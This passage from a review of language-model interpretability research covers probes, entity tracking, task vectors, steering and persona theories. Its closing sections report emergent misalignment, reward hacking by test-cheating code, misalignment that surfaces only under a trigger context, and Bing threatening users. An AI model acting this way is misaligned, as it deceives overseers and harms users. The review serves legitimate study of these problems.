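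The new probe did do worse, so the original probe must have been getting some of its information about the movements from the model. Unlike the Othello researchers, Jin and Rinard did not edit this information to see whether the programs changed. Rinard told MIT News that their results are consistent with the model using its internal simulation to solve the task, but that the experiments weren't designed to test whether it does.

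### Objects in boxes

Researchers often test the same ability in ordinary language, using descriptions of objects that move between containers. Suppose a text begins with an apple in Box 0, a peach in Box 1, and a clock and a jar in Box 2. The next instructions are to add a watch to Box 1, take the jar out of Box 2, and move the apple from Box 0 to Box 1. The model then has to complete "Box 1 contains the". Box 1 started with the peach and gained the watch and then the apple, so the answer has to include all three, although no sentence in the text lists them together.

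A reader could keep track of every box and update the list after each sentence, or wait for the question and then search the text for whatever concerns Box 1. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined which strategy is closer to what language models do. They studied Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), CodeLlama (13 billion) and Llama 3.1 (70 billion), all released in 2023 or 2024.

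The researchers trained linear probes on CodeLlama's activations at the last word before the answer. Probes trained to identify which box each object was in were right less than 30 percent of the time for objects the text had mentioned, compared with about 12 percent by chance. Probes trained only to detect whether an object was in the box from the question were right almost 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The model apparently gathers information about one box when the question arrives, rather than keeping a list of all the boxes. It also doesn't go through the changes to that box one by one in successive layers.

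Because a failed probe is inconclusive, Tang and colleagues also investigated how the model finds its answer. To find an object that somebody has put in a box, attention heads use the box number in the question to locate the right place in the text, and other heads then copy the object from there. When an object is removed, the activations at its name contain what the researchers call a "remove tag", which later makes that object less likely to appear in the answer. Erasing this tag brought the object back into the answer. A probe could also read the removal from the activations at the box number, but erasing it there had no effect on the removed object.

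The tag therefore applies to the object in general, whichever box it was in. This was no problem in the standard test, where each object appears only once. Tang and colleagues predicted that the models would make mistakes in three situations where the box matters, and wrote 300 examples of each. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object:

| Situation | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
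|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove it from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes contain a pill, and the text removes one of the pills | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes the peach from one box and then puts it in another | 62% | 1% |

In the first two situations, erasing the tag restored the missing object in 59 to 74 percent of the failures, which is good evidence that the tag causes many of those failures. A house-sitter's assistant that worked this way could read "throw out the fern in the kitchen" and then leave the bedroom fern off its watering list. Llama did much better in the third situation, which shows that a larger model can avoid at least one of these mistakes.

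### Stories about tidying a room

Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) thought the boxes were more like a logic puzzle than like reading, so for *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* they wrote a program that generates short stories. In one, Sophia puts a key into a blue basket, notices a photo there, and moves the key to a box and the photo to a bag. The reader then has to say where the key is. The simplest stories have one object in one place, and the hardest have four objects in four places.

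The researchers tested 48 people on all but the hardest stories. They gave participants 40 seconds to read a story and 15 seconds to respond. Among those who scored at least 50 percent, average accuracy was 75.3 percent when they wrote the answer and 79.3 percent when they chose between two options. Accuracy on written answers fell from 87.2 percent on the simplest stories to 65.0 percent on the hardest ones people saw. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference.

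To choose between the two options, a language model assigned probabilities to two versions of a sentence continuing the story, in which someone picks up the object from either the right place or a wrong one. The model passed if it gave the right version a higher probability. The smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, scored 53.5 percent, barely better than guessing. The one with 410 million parameters matched people, and the largest, with 12 billion, scored 89.6 percent. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, made almost no mistakes even on the hardest stories.

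Accuracy changed by no more than 3 percentage points when the stories replaced "ring" with the invented word "rint", or had someone put happiness into a drawer, so familiar combinations of words don't explain this success. Instruction tuning greatly improved the answers that models wrote themselves but didn't improve their choices between continuations, so base models could already do most of the tracking.

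This seems to conflict with earlier work on boxes, but the tasks differ. Kim and Schuster found that models trained only on text failed the box task even with 175 billion parameters, and a later study found reliable tracking only in models with extra training on code. The box task requires a model to list everything in one container, while Drożdż and Heilbron ask only where one object is. In their published example stories, the last place named for the object is always the right answer, so a model could find it with a search like the one Tang and colleagues describe, without keeping track of the rest of the room. The models also have an advantage over people in the comparison, because they can attend to every word of the story while they answer.

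The two studies are therefore compatible. Models can answer many questions about a changing situation, sometimes better than people under time pressure, but they may do it by looking up the relevant facts when asked. Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge that correct answers can't show which method a model uses.

### Good predictions from a faulty map

A model can make near-perfect predictions without an accurate internal model of the situation. Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through a city and tested whether they had learned a consistent street map. Two routes that end at the same corner allow the same next turns, so a model with a correct map must treat them alike, and it must distinguish routes that end at corners with different exits. The test therefore compares whole sequences as well as next turns. According to Drożdż and Heilbron's summary, the models predicted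 turns almost perfectly, but their internal maps made no spatial sense. Many corners on a regular street grid allow the same turns, so a model can often predict a possible turn without tracking its location. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues found a similar problem in models trained on the paths of planets, which failed to recover Newton's mechanics.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, looked for such faults in chess by having an opponent provoke them. They call a model sound if its chosen move is legal after every possible sequence of legal moves, so a single illegal move shows that a model isn't sound. They trained 24 models on games that were random, played by people or played by chess programs. In ordinary tests, the models with the most training data chose legal moves at least 99.75 percent of the time.

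The most effective opponent considers all its legal moves and picks the one after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. None of the 24 models was sound. This opponent forced an illegal move in at least 97 percent of games against every model trained on random games. Against a model trained on 16 million human games, it did so in just under 40 percent of games, but in 86 percent when play started from positions reached by 60 random moves. The model had apparently made fewer illegal moves in the earlier games because they stayed close to positions that human players reach.

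Balogh and Jelasity also doubt that these models use the board that a probe finds in them. When the researchers chose moves to confuse the probe, the models sometimes made illegal moves. For the models trained on the most data, at least 80 percent of these moves were also illegal on the board that the probe read, so the models made them even though the information to rule them out was there. However, the probes read only the last layer, where the choice of move is almost complete, which weakens this evidence against an internal board. Nanda and colleagues had found the Othello board in the middle layers, and the chess models could also have used a board in earlier layers.

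### A map that goes unused

A model can also build an accurate map from its context and then fail to use it. In a task by Lepori and colleagues (2026), each square of a hidden grid is named after a fruit. The model receives only the sequence of fruits on a random walk between neighbouring squares, so consecutive fruits are neighbours on the grid. It then receives a few example pairs, such as "lime" and "fig", in which the second fruit is two squares to the right of the first, and has to complete a new pair. Earlier research had shown that the layout of such a grid appears in a model's activations, but the models Lepori and colleagues tested, including commercial ones, still failed the task.

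In September 2026, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues showed in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* that solved examples improved performance in nine models from seven families. They put up to 32 examples before the question, each with the fruits in different positions so that the model couldn't copy the answer. But in the three Qwen3 models they examined in detail, a probe identified neighbouring fruits equally well with and without the examples, so the examples had not improved the models' map of the fruits.

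Solved examples in the prompt had apparently made the models use the map more. Matsutani and colleagues erased the part of the activations that held the map, and compared the damage with that from erasing a random part of the same size. The difference was larger when the prompt contained examples. The map had also moved to a different part of the activations, so a probe trained on prompts with examples failed on prompts without them. The move may have made the map easier for later steps to read, though the experiments don't prove that it caused the improvement. The original failure resembles that of Dennett's first robot, which had the fact about the bomb in its memory but didn't use it in its plan.

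### What a probe and an edit can establish

Matsutani and colleagues say that a model contains a world model if a probe can recover a relevant property of the world from the model's activations and those activations help cause its predictions. If an experiment shows both, it is evidence that, on texts like those tested, the network represents that property and uses it for the kind of output tested. The experiment doesn't show that the representation is complete, that it stays accurate on unusual texts, that the network uses nothing else, or that the network would use the same information for a different task.

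Even this conclusion requires comparing the probe with a predictor that uses only the text. In 2024, Chen and colleagues reported that probes could read a user's age, gender, education and social status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat, with accuracies of 94 to 98 percent. Garg's classifiers reached 92 to 98 percent from the wording of the conversations alone. Language models had written these conversations while playing users with the given attributes, which made the attributes easy to infer from the wording. The model may still represent its users, but these scores are not evidence that it does. Probes for the locations of places around the world did much better in this kind of comparison. The spelling of the names explained 61 percent of the variation in location, while the activations of Llama 2 explained 88 to 91 percent.

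The edit also has to produce the specific answer that fits the new situation. If performance just gets worse after researchers erase something, as in the fruit experiment, they know it mattered but not exactly what the network used it for. The Othello edits are stronger evidence because the network switched to moves that were legal on the altered board.

Two results together would show that the assistant represents the plastic orchid as plastic and uses this when it gives advice about watering. A probe would have to predict "plastic" more accurately from the activations than is possible from the surrounding words alone, and changing the activations to represent "living" would have to make the assistant recommend watering the orchid. Even then, the assistant might not use this information in other tasks, and could put the orchid on a list of plants to repot. Philosophers disagree about whether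 passing such a test would amount to understanding.

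## 2023–2026: how an instruction takes effect inside the network

A user could ask a model to turn the same note to the house-sitter into a watering schedule, translate it into French or list its spelling mistakes. Even if the network accurately represents the flat and its plants, something in its activations has to determine which of these the model writes. In 2023, two research groups showed that for simple tasks a single vector, a list of numbers of the kind a network holds at each token, can be enough.

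### A task in one vector

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts like "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model should complete with "Yellow". They suspected that the model first works out the rule from the examples and then applies it to the last word. To separate the two steps, they gave the model the examples followed by a different word, such as "Plum", and copied the model's activations at the final arrow in a middle layer. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the activations at the arrow with the copied ones, which they called a task vector. If the task vector carries the rule, the model should still answer "Yellow".

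The researchers tested this on 18 tasks, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital. With a task vector in place of the examples, the models kept about 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy they had with the examples in the prompt. With neither, they reached only 10 to 20 percent. A task vector could also override the examples. In one test, the examples put verbs into the past tense, but the researchers inserted the vector for the "-ing" form, and the model produced the right "-ing" form 95 percent of the time.

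Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the parts of the network that supply this information. They gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, many prompts with examples of a task and recorded the average output of each attention head at the last token. Then they shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer showed the rule, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the intact prompts. They scored each head $a$ by how much this raised the probability of the right answer $y$:

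$$\mathrm{CIE}(a) = P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt, } a \text{ replaced}) - P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

The researchers selected the 10 of GPT-J's 448 attention heads with the highest average causal indirect effect (CIE). For each task, they added up these heads' average outputs and called the sum the task's function vector.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) uses pairs of opposites to illustrate how a function vector is inserted. The vector comes from prompts such as "hot: cold, fast: slow", each ending in a new word and a colon. The new prompt is "good:", which could continue in many ways. The experimenter adds the vector to the activations at the colon, about a third of the way through the network, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. The model then answers "bad". The vector is an average over prompts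 about many different words, so it can't simply contain this answer.

Across six tasks, GPT-J answered 5.5 percent of such bare prompts correctly without a function vector and 57.5 percent with one. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 improved from 8.2 to 83.8 percent. Todd and colleagues counted only questions that the model could answer after seeing ten examples, so the figures measure how much of an existing ability the vector can trigger. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J completed a sentence about what a word usually means, it gave the opposite 0.3 percent of the time without the vector and 67.7 percent of the time with it.

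Earlier experiments had suggested that models often use a prompt only to identify what kind of answer it calls for. Function vectors contain such information. The one for capitals, for example, might make the names of cities more likely. But when researchers tried to reconstruct function vectors from the words they made more likely, the reconstructions were less effective than the originals, so the originals must contain something more.

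A function vector doesn't perform the task by itself. Its effect dropped sharply when the researchers inserted it in a late layer, with few layers left to act on it. They concluded that it triggers a procedure in the layers that follow, much as a line in a computer program can call a function defined elsewhere. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that networks build such vectors, which it calls task vectors, as weighted sums of the examples in the prompt, but it describes the mechanism as still poorly understood.

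### The same task in words

People usually tell an assistant what to do instead of showing it examples. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) asked whether both methods produce the same internal state. A model can learn that it should name capitals either from the instruction "Map a country to its capital city" or from a few pairs such as Japan and Tokyo. They computed function vectors from written instructions for about 50 tasks. Instead of the shuffled examples, they used text that didn't describe the task, such as Wikipedia passages or instructions for something else.

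These instruction-based vectors also worked. In the best models, inserting them into prompts without an instruction raised accuracy from below 20 percent to above 50. But they came mostly from different attention heads than the example-based vectors. The 20 most effective heads for instructions and the 20 most effective for examples had 7 in common in the Llama 3.2 models with 3 billion parameters, and only 4 in the Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion. Both overlaps are still larger than chance, since two random sets of 20 would share less than one head on average in models of this size. The influence of instructions was also less concentrated in a few heads than the influence of examples.

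A model can therefore reach the same answer by partly different routes, depending on how the prompt presents the task. This may explain why prompts that combine an instruction with examples often work well. Inserting both vectors usually worked better than inserting one, but inserting the same vector twice sometimes did about as well, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger intervention. Davidson and colleagues also say they can't rule out a common representation that their method failed to find.

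Post-training affected function vectors from instructions more than those from examples. In the OLMo-2 family, whose developers released a version of the model after each stage of training, vectors from examples worked well even in the base model, while vectors from instructions worked less well. The instruction vectors became more effective after training on sample answers and again after preference tuning, but a final stage of reinforcement learning changed little.

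The researchers also took instruction-based vectors from post-trained models and inserted them into the corresponding base models. In three of the base models, the vectors worked nearly as well as in the post-trained ones, but in the Llama 3.2 models they had little effect or a slightly negative one. At least some base models can evidently perform these tasks once they receive a suitable signal.

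### Steering towards an instruction

Many instructions limit how a model answers without changing the question. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, isolated such instructions by subtraction. They wrote pairs of prompts, such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with and without a demand for JSON, a format for structured data. For each layer, they computed

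$$v = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(x_i^{+} - x_i\right)$$

where $x_i$ stands for the activations at the last token of request $i$, and $x_i^{+}$ for those at the last token of the same request with the instruction added. Averaging over $N$ requests removes most of what is specific to football players and leaves what the instruction contributes. The researchers then added a scaled version of $v$ to the activations at one layer while the model processed a request and wrote its answer. This technique is called steering.

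The researchers tested four models with up to 9 billion parameters. Without a written instruction, the models met formatting demands about 10 percent of the time by accident, for example by writing a sentence without commas. Steering raised this to about 30 percent. When the prompt did contain the instruction, the models complied 60 to 90 percent of the time, and steering clearly improved compliance in two of the four. The researchers could also adjust the strength of the effect. As they increased the weight of a vector for brevity, one model's film plot shrank from 324 words to 23.

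The failures help show what the vectors contain. Steering worked poorly for an instruction to end the answer with a particular sentence, because that sentence was different in each prompt. The average over these prompts could preserve at most the general demand for a closing sentence, not its wording. Similarly, a vector averaged over many requests for watering advice would lose the fact that the orchid in the house-sitter's note is plastic.

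The vector for an instruction to avoid a word made that word more likely to appear. The activations at the end of the prompt apparently represented the word more strongly than the ban on it. To suppress the word, Stolfo and colleagues had to subtract the vector for including it instead. In one example, a model told not to use the word "step" wrote "By following these steps", and the subtraction removed the word.

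Steering can also damage the answer, and some of the steered models produced repetitive or nonsensical text. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) attributes such problems partly to applying the same settings throughout an answer, and proposes adjusting the steering strength at every step. In an extreme case described in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), researchers at Anthropic held an internal feature of Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model generated an answer identifying itself as the bridge.

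Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence that the feature helps cause what the model writes, which they consider necessary for it to count as a representation of the bridge. But an experiment at ten times the normal strength gives little evidence of what the feature does at ordinary levels. The function vectors are better evidence of ordinary behavior because they are sums of what the heads produce when the model performs the task.

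### Predicting whether a model will comply

The activations at the end of a prompt may indicate whether the model is about to follow the instruction, as well as what the instruction is. In *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict compliance before the model had written anything. On new requests, the probes achieved an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.88. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random case of compliance higher than a random failure, so guessing would give 0.5.

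The probes did hardly better than chance on types of instruction missing from their training data, so they had not detected a general signal that the model would follow an instruction. Steering the models along the probes' direction increased compliance only slightly. Heo and colleagues also found that this direction was more closely related to how a prompt was phrased than to how difficult the task or the instruction was. Rewording a request might therefore help a model follow it, even if its meaning stays the same.

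### Colour or flight

These experiments show that activations can carry a task, but not how a written instruction leads the network to one answer rather than another. To find out, Bigoulaeva and colleagues compared the internals of the base, instruction-tuned and preference-tuned versions of OLMo-2 at 1 and 7 billion parameters.

The main tasks come in pairs that differ only in the instruction. In one pair, the model has to either name an animal's colour or say whether it can fly. In the other, it has to give either an adjective's opposite or its comparative form.

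For each item, the researchers first ran the model on the whole prompt, for example the instruction about colour followed by "raven". They copied the activations at the last token of the instruction, a full stop or a colon. In a second run, the prompt contained only a meaningless filler token and "raven". They replaced the filler's activations at one or more layers with the copied ones and checked whether "black" became a more likely answer.

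They measured this mainly by the answer's reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer is the most probable token, 1/2 if it is second and 1/10 if it is tenth. The table shows the largest average increase that copying one or two layers produced in the 1-billion-parameter models:

| Task | Base | Instruction-tuned | Preference-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite of an adjective | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
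| Comparative form | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Animal's colour | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Whether it can fly | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

### A digest that forms before the input

In these models, information only flows forward through the text, so the activations at the full stop can't depend on "raven", which comes later. Since copying them still helped, the network must have condensed at least part of the instruction into a usable form before it processed the animal's name. Bigoulaeva and colleagues call these activations instruction vectors and describe them as a digest of the instruction.

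Tasks shown by example seem to work differently. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that effective function vectors appear almost only at the colons right before the answers. An instruction can state the complete task in advance, but a list of examples may not show where the task description ends and the question begins.

The digests at the full stop are probably incomplete. An increase of 0.17 in reciprocal rank is about what a single answer gains by moving from far down the list to sixth place, so the patch often left the right answer below first place. On two of four harder tasks, counting objects and deciding whether a reply implies yes or no, copying one or two layers had no measurable effect on the answer's rank in the 1-billion-parameter models. In normal use, the words of the instruction remain in the context, so the network can use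 them directly as well as the digest.

To test whether digests of different instructions are distinct, Bigoulaeva and colleagues used a chatbot to help write 200 paraphrases of each instruction. Linear probes on the activations identified a paraphrase's task with more than 98 percent accuracy, in both base and post-trained models. This is weaker evidence than the patching, because most paraphrases of the instruction about colour presumably contain the word "colour", so a classifier using only the words might do nearly as well.

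### Two layers together

Copying the digest at two layers often helped more than the effects of copying each layer separately would suggest. Bigoulaeva and colleagues call this superadditivity and write it as

$$f(x_i \cup x_j) \ge f(x_i) + f(x_j)$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the copied activations at layers $i$ and $j$, and $f$ is the improvement in the answer. As an illustration, consider the base model with 1 billion parameters and the question of whether an animal can fly. Copying layers 4 and 8 together raised the reciprocal rank by 0.17. No single layer raised it by more than 0.05, so the separate effects of these two layers add up to at most 0.10.

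Superadditivity is common among the most effective pairs of layers, but it doesn't hold for every pair. In the preference-tuned model of the same size, copying layer 0 raised the reciprocal rank for opposites by 0.10 and copying layer 3 raised it by 0.11, but copying both raised it by only 0.07.

Part of the effect may also come from the experiment itself. If the researchers copy only layer 8, the earlier layers process "raven" with a meaningless filler beside it. If they copy only layer 4, the later layers develop the digest without the words of the instruction. Copying both is closer to the network's normal state, so the better result isn't surprising.

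Even so, the result matters for the many methods that test a network by changing one component at a time and treating those with little effect as unimportant. In the example about flight, such a test could dismiss layers 4 and 8, although together they have the largest effect of any pair. The probes need only a simple weighted sum of the activations to identify the task, but adding up the effects of patching single layers doesn't predict how the network will use those activations.

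### Selecting a pathway

Because patching single components could mislead them, Bigoulaeva and colleagues developed a method that leaves the network unchanged. They treated each step of the computation as linear, which is accurate only close to the current input, and split the network's output into contributions from many paths. Each path leads from one token of the prompt through a series of layers to the answer. There are too many paths to check, so they followed only the strongest attention links. They kept the paths that would by themselves put the right answer among the 100 most probable tokens.

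More of these paths usually started at the last token of the instruction than at any later token. The instruction about flight was an exception, but it also supports the idea of an early digest. Its first sentence is "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly", and its second tells the model to print "yes" or "no". Most paths started at the full stop after the first sentence, where the instruction was already complete enough to act on.

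The researchers then recorded which attention heads lay on the paths for each task. The heads in the earliest layers were nearly the same for most instructions, while those in later layers differed from task to task. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that the network builds the digest with machinery common to all instructions, and that the digest selects which later pathway processes the input. On this account, "raven" goes through one set of heads if the digest is about colour and another if it is about flight. This is close to Todd and colleagues' view that a function vector triggers a procedure elsewhere in the network.

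The researchers found that the base model forms digests of the same kind, but they argue that only instruction tuning lets these digests select a pathway. If so, pretraining teaches a model to tell a question about colour from a question about flight, and post-training makes that distinction control what the model does next. This would explain why Hewitt and colleagues could get a base model to follow instructions by training it on answers alone.

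There is good evidence that the base model forms a digest, but weaker evidence that it lacks the selection. For opposites, the most effective sets of three layers mostly included layers 0 and 1 in the base model and layer 14 or 15 in the post-trained ones, which fits the idea that post-training ties the digest to later processing. However, copying the base model's digest improved its answers at least as much as copying did in the post-trained models of the same size. Among models with 7 billion parameters, the post-trained ones did benefit more. The researchers traced paths only in the smaller models and didn't switch off a pathway to check whether the model then failed at just one of the tasks.

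Davidson and colleagues' results suggest a more cautious version of the claim. Instruction-based vectors had some effect in the OLMo-2 base model and became more effective with post-training. Stolfo and colleagues also found that vectors from post-trained models could steer base models, in one case better than the base model's own vectors did. The later pathways therefore seem to exist at least partly before post-training, and the base model's digest may activate them only weakly.

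### From short tasks to real requests

All of these experiments used much simpler instructions than people give to assistants. Hendel and colleagues considered only single-token answers, and Bigoulaeva and colleagues chose short, one-step tasks. They also kept the instruction separate from the input so they could look at the point between the two. "Water the plants while I'm away" has no such point, because "the plants" is both part of the instruction and what the house-sitter has to deal with. Following it well involves many decisions over several weeks, and it's unclear whether one early digest could guide all of them.

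Model size is another limitation. Todd and colleagues found function vectors in a model with 70 billion parameters, but the work on written instructions used models with at most 13 billion. Larger models follow unfamiliar instructions much better, so they may also process them differently.

None of these studies examined a long list of instructions or two written instructions that contradict each other. Stolfo and colleagues steered a model towards a format and a length at the same time, but these demands were compatible, and the researchers expected conflicting ones to cause trouble. Hendel and colleagues did create a conflict between a prompt's examples and an inserted vector, but an ordinary user can't insert a vector. If a system prompt forbids watering at night and the user asks for it at midnight, the network may form a compact representation of each instruction, but these experiments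 don't show which one would then determine how the network processes the request.

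## 2023–2026: system prompts, speakers and the character the model plays

To continue a text well, a language model has to infer what kind of text it is and who is writing. The essay *llms roleplay characters* contrasts a slangy post about the Lord of the Rings films with a notice that a board meeting has moved from Tuesday to Thursday. After a few lines of either, a reader can picture the writer, a fan on Tumblr or an executive's assistant, and guess how the text continues.

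Base models are good at inferring who wrote a text. For Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, a journalist gave 143 words of a recent article by a colleague, Timothy B. Lee, to the base version of Llama 3.1. The model identified Lee as the author, although the article was published after the model's release.

Assistants make similar inferences when the usual clues are missing. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the role markers that normally surround a user's message. The model closed the quotation marks and added technical settings, as if the sentence came from a file of programming notes. With the markers, the sentence is a user's request to an assistant, and a poem is the likely continuation.

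### Role play

Developers can turn a base model into a simple assistant by preceding the user's words with a short script that introduces a helpful AI assistant and gives sample dialogue. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that the most plausible continuation is then the reply such an assistant would give, so the model plays that part. The conversation becomes part of the script and can change the role. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users and declared its love to others. Shanahan and colleagues point out that rejected lovers and rogue computers are familiar characters in the novels and screenplays that models are trained on.

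A model doesn't have to settle on one character before a conversation begins, whereas an actor usually knows the part before the play starts. Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to a player in a game of 20 questions. A person thinks of an object and then answers yes or no to each question. A chatbot can play without choosing an object, as long as each answer is consistent with the earlier ones. If the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. Similarly, the model's output at any point is compatible with many characters, and each new line of the conversation rules some of them out.

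Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that a model could record an object at the start if it writes hidden notes before it answers. Many current assistants write such notes. The paper also deals mainly with base models, so its conclusion that no speaker with aims of its own stands behind the characters is less secure for models with extensive post-training.

### A thin part

ChatGPT's first system prompt began with the statement that "Assistant" was a large language model trained by OpenAI. According to Understanding AI, an actor hired in 2022 to play a helpful, honest and harmless AI would not have known whether to sound robotic or sarcastic. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in the essay "the void" (2025) that this left the core of the character undefined. Pretraining text offered little help, because it contained stories about computers but no records of such an assistant at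 work. The model had to fill in the missing details from whatever was available. Later models could also draw on what people had written about earlier chatbots.

Developers then described the character in more detail. In January 2023, OpenAI changed the opening to "You are ChatGPT", and Anthropic later trained Claude on descriptions of a character with an interest in ethics. This may not have closed the gap, though. In 2026, nostalgebraist wrote in *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)* that the characters seemed to have become less coherent even as the models became more capable.

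### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic turned the idea of role play into a claim about training. In pretraining, a model learns to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one persona, called the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished product behaves. Marks and colleagues call this the persona selection model and present it as a summary of ideas others had already proposed.

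Some of their evidence comes from behaviour that nobody would deliberately train. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. In another test, the researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with an unfinished sentence about a secret goal, and the model filled in making paperclips as the goal. Paperclips are the standard example in stories about AI taking over the world, so the model probably borrowed the goal from them.

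Evidence from the models' internal activations is stronger. OpenAI researchers found a feature in GPT-4o that becomes more active when training has made the model misbehave widely. The same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Strengthening or weakening it changes how much the model misbehaves. Other researchers found a direction in the activations of three models that tracks how far the model is acting as an assistant. They also found it in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful human professionals. Understanding AI reports that the models drifted away from the assistant end of this direction in simulated conversations about AI consciousness or a user's depression, and that pushing the activations back restored the usual behaviour.

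A third line of research identified directions in models' internal activations that correspond to traits such as flattery, and found that training data, system prompts and examples in the context can all move a model along them. A system prompt such as "You are a cheerful plant expert" therefore seems to act partly on the same internal traits that training shapes, as well as telling the model what to do.

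Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account covers. They warn that current tools may be better at finding features left over from pretraining than new ones, which would bias the evidence in favour of their account. They also report an experiment that counts against its strictest version, in which a post-trained model only predicts what the Assistant would write. In the experiment, the Assistant's preferences affected the model's predictions of a user's words. A user's message announced that a coin flip would decide between a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and one it strongly disprefers, and the model had to complete the user's sentence with the result. In one example, it gave the preferred outcome a probability of 88 percent and the other 1 percent, while its base model typically gave each about half.

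The account is also hard to refute. Marks and colleagues attribute humanlike behaviour to the character, and mistakes no person would make, such as ranking 9.11 above 9.9, to the network's limited ability to portray that character. Both explanations are plausible, but together they leave few observations that could count against the account. Its surprising predictions about training offer a better test.

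### When the instruction asks for the bad behaviour

In 2025, Jan Betley and others trained models to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Models trained on the same code showed no such broad change when the requests asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security.

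Marks and colleagues explain the difference by asking what sort of character would give a certain answer to a certain request. They compare training to Bayesian updating, in which each example is evidence about the character. For a request $x$, an answer $y$ and a possible character $c$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, c)\,P(c)$$

if the request alone reveals nothing about the character. Suppose an honest assistant would put a security hole into code unasked once in 1,000 times, and a malicious one every second time. A single such example then makes the malicious character 500 times as likely relative to the honest one. If a teacher has asked for flawed code, both characters would write it almost every time, and the example reveals very little. Marks and colleagues use the comparison of a child. Praise for bullying teaches the child to be a bully, but praise for playing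 a bully in the school play teaches the child to act.

Developers can use this deliberately by adding a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts and leaving it out after training, a technique called inoculation prompting. In experiments Anthropic describes, models trained on programs that cheat on tests learned to cheat. For example, if the task is to find a number's smallest prime divisor and the only test is that 10 should give 2, a cheating program returns 2 for every number. But when every training prompt asked for code that worked only on the given test, the trained model wrote correct solutions to ordinary prompts.

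*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* measured how requesting a bad trait in the training prompts affected wider misbehaviour in three 6.9-billion-parameter models. Without the request, 6.6 to 7.3 percent of answers were misaligned. A strongly worded request reduced this to between 0.2 and 0.3 percent.

The instruction can also stop a model from learning one habit while it still learns another. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and others trained a model on answers that were always in Spanish and in capital letters. The training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", and the model later answered ordinary requests in English but still in capitals. Because the instruction already accounted for the Spanish, the model learned only the capitals from training.

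### Other explanations

This last result can be explained without assuming that the model plays a character. Training changes the weights most when the right continuation was improbable. An instruction to speak Spanish makes Spanish probable from the start, so the model has little left to learn about it. A related technique supports this simpler explanation. The blog post *Inoculation prompting* notes that a bad trait also becomes weaker when researchers steer the activations towards it during training and stop afterwards. In that case there is no instruction for the model to interpret as evidence of character.

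A more troubling possibility is that the model learns the bad behaviour but ties it to the wording of the training prompt. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, tested this in seven experimental setups and found that training with a fixed prompt, even one unrelated to the trait, can keep the trait from appearing when the prompt is absent. The trait that developers wanted to keep may also weaken. Riché and Warncke couldn't determine how much of inoculation prompting's success this link to the prompt explains, and the share seems to vary strongly between setups.

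Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, returned to the insecure code written for teaching. GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but an average of 7.1 percent of their answers were misaligned when the same questions were presented as preparation for a class. Models trained on secure code gave almost none in either case. The requests for insecure code in the training data had therefore hidden some of the misalignment from the standard questions. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3 percent.

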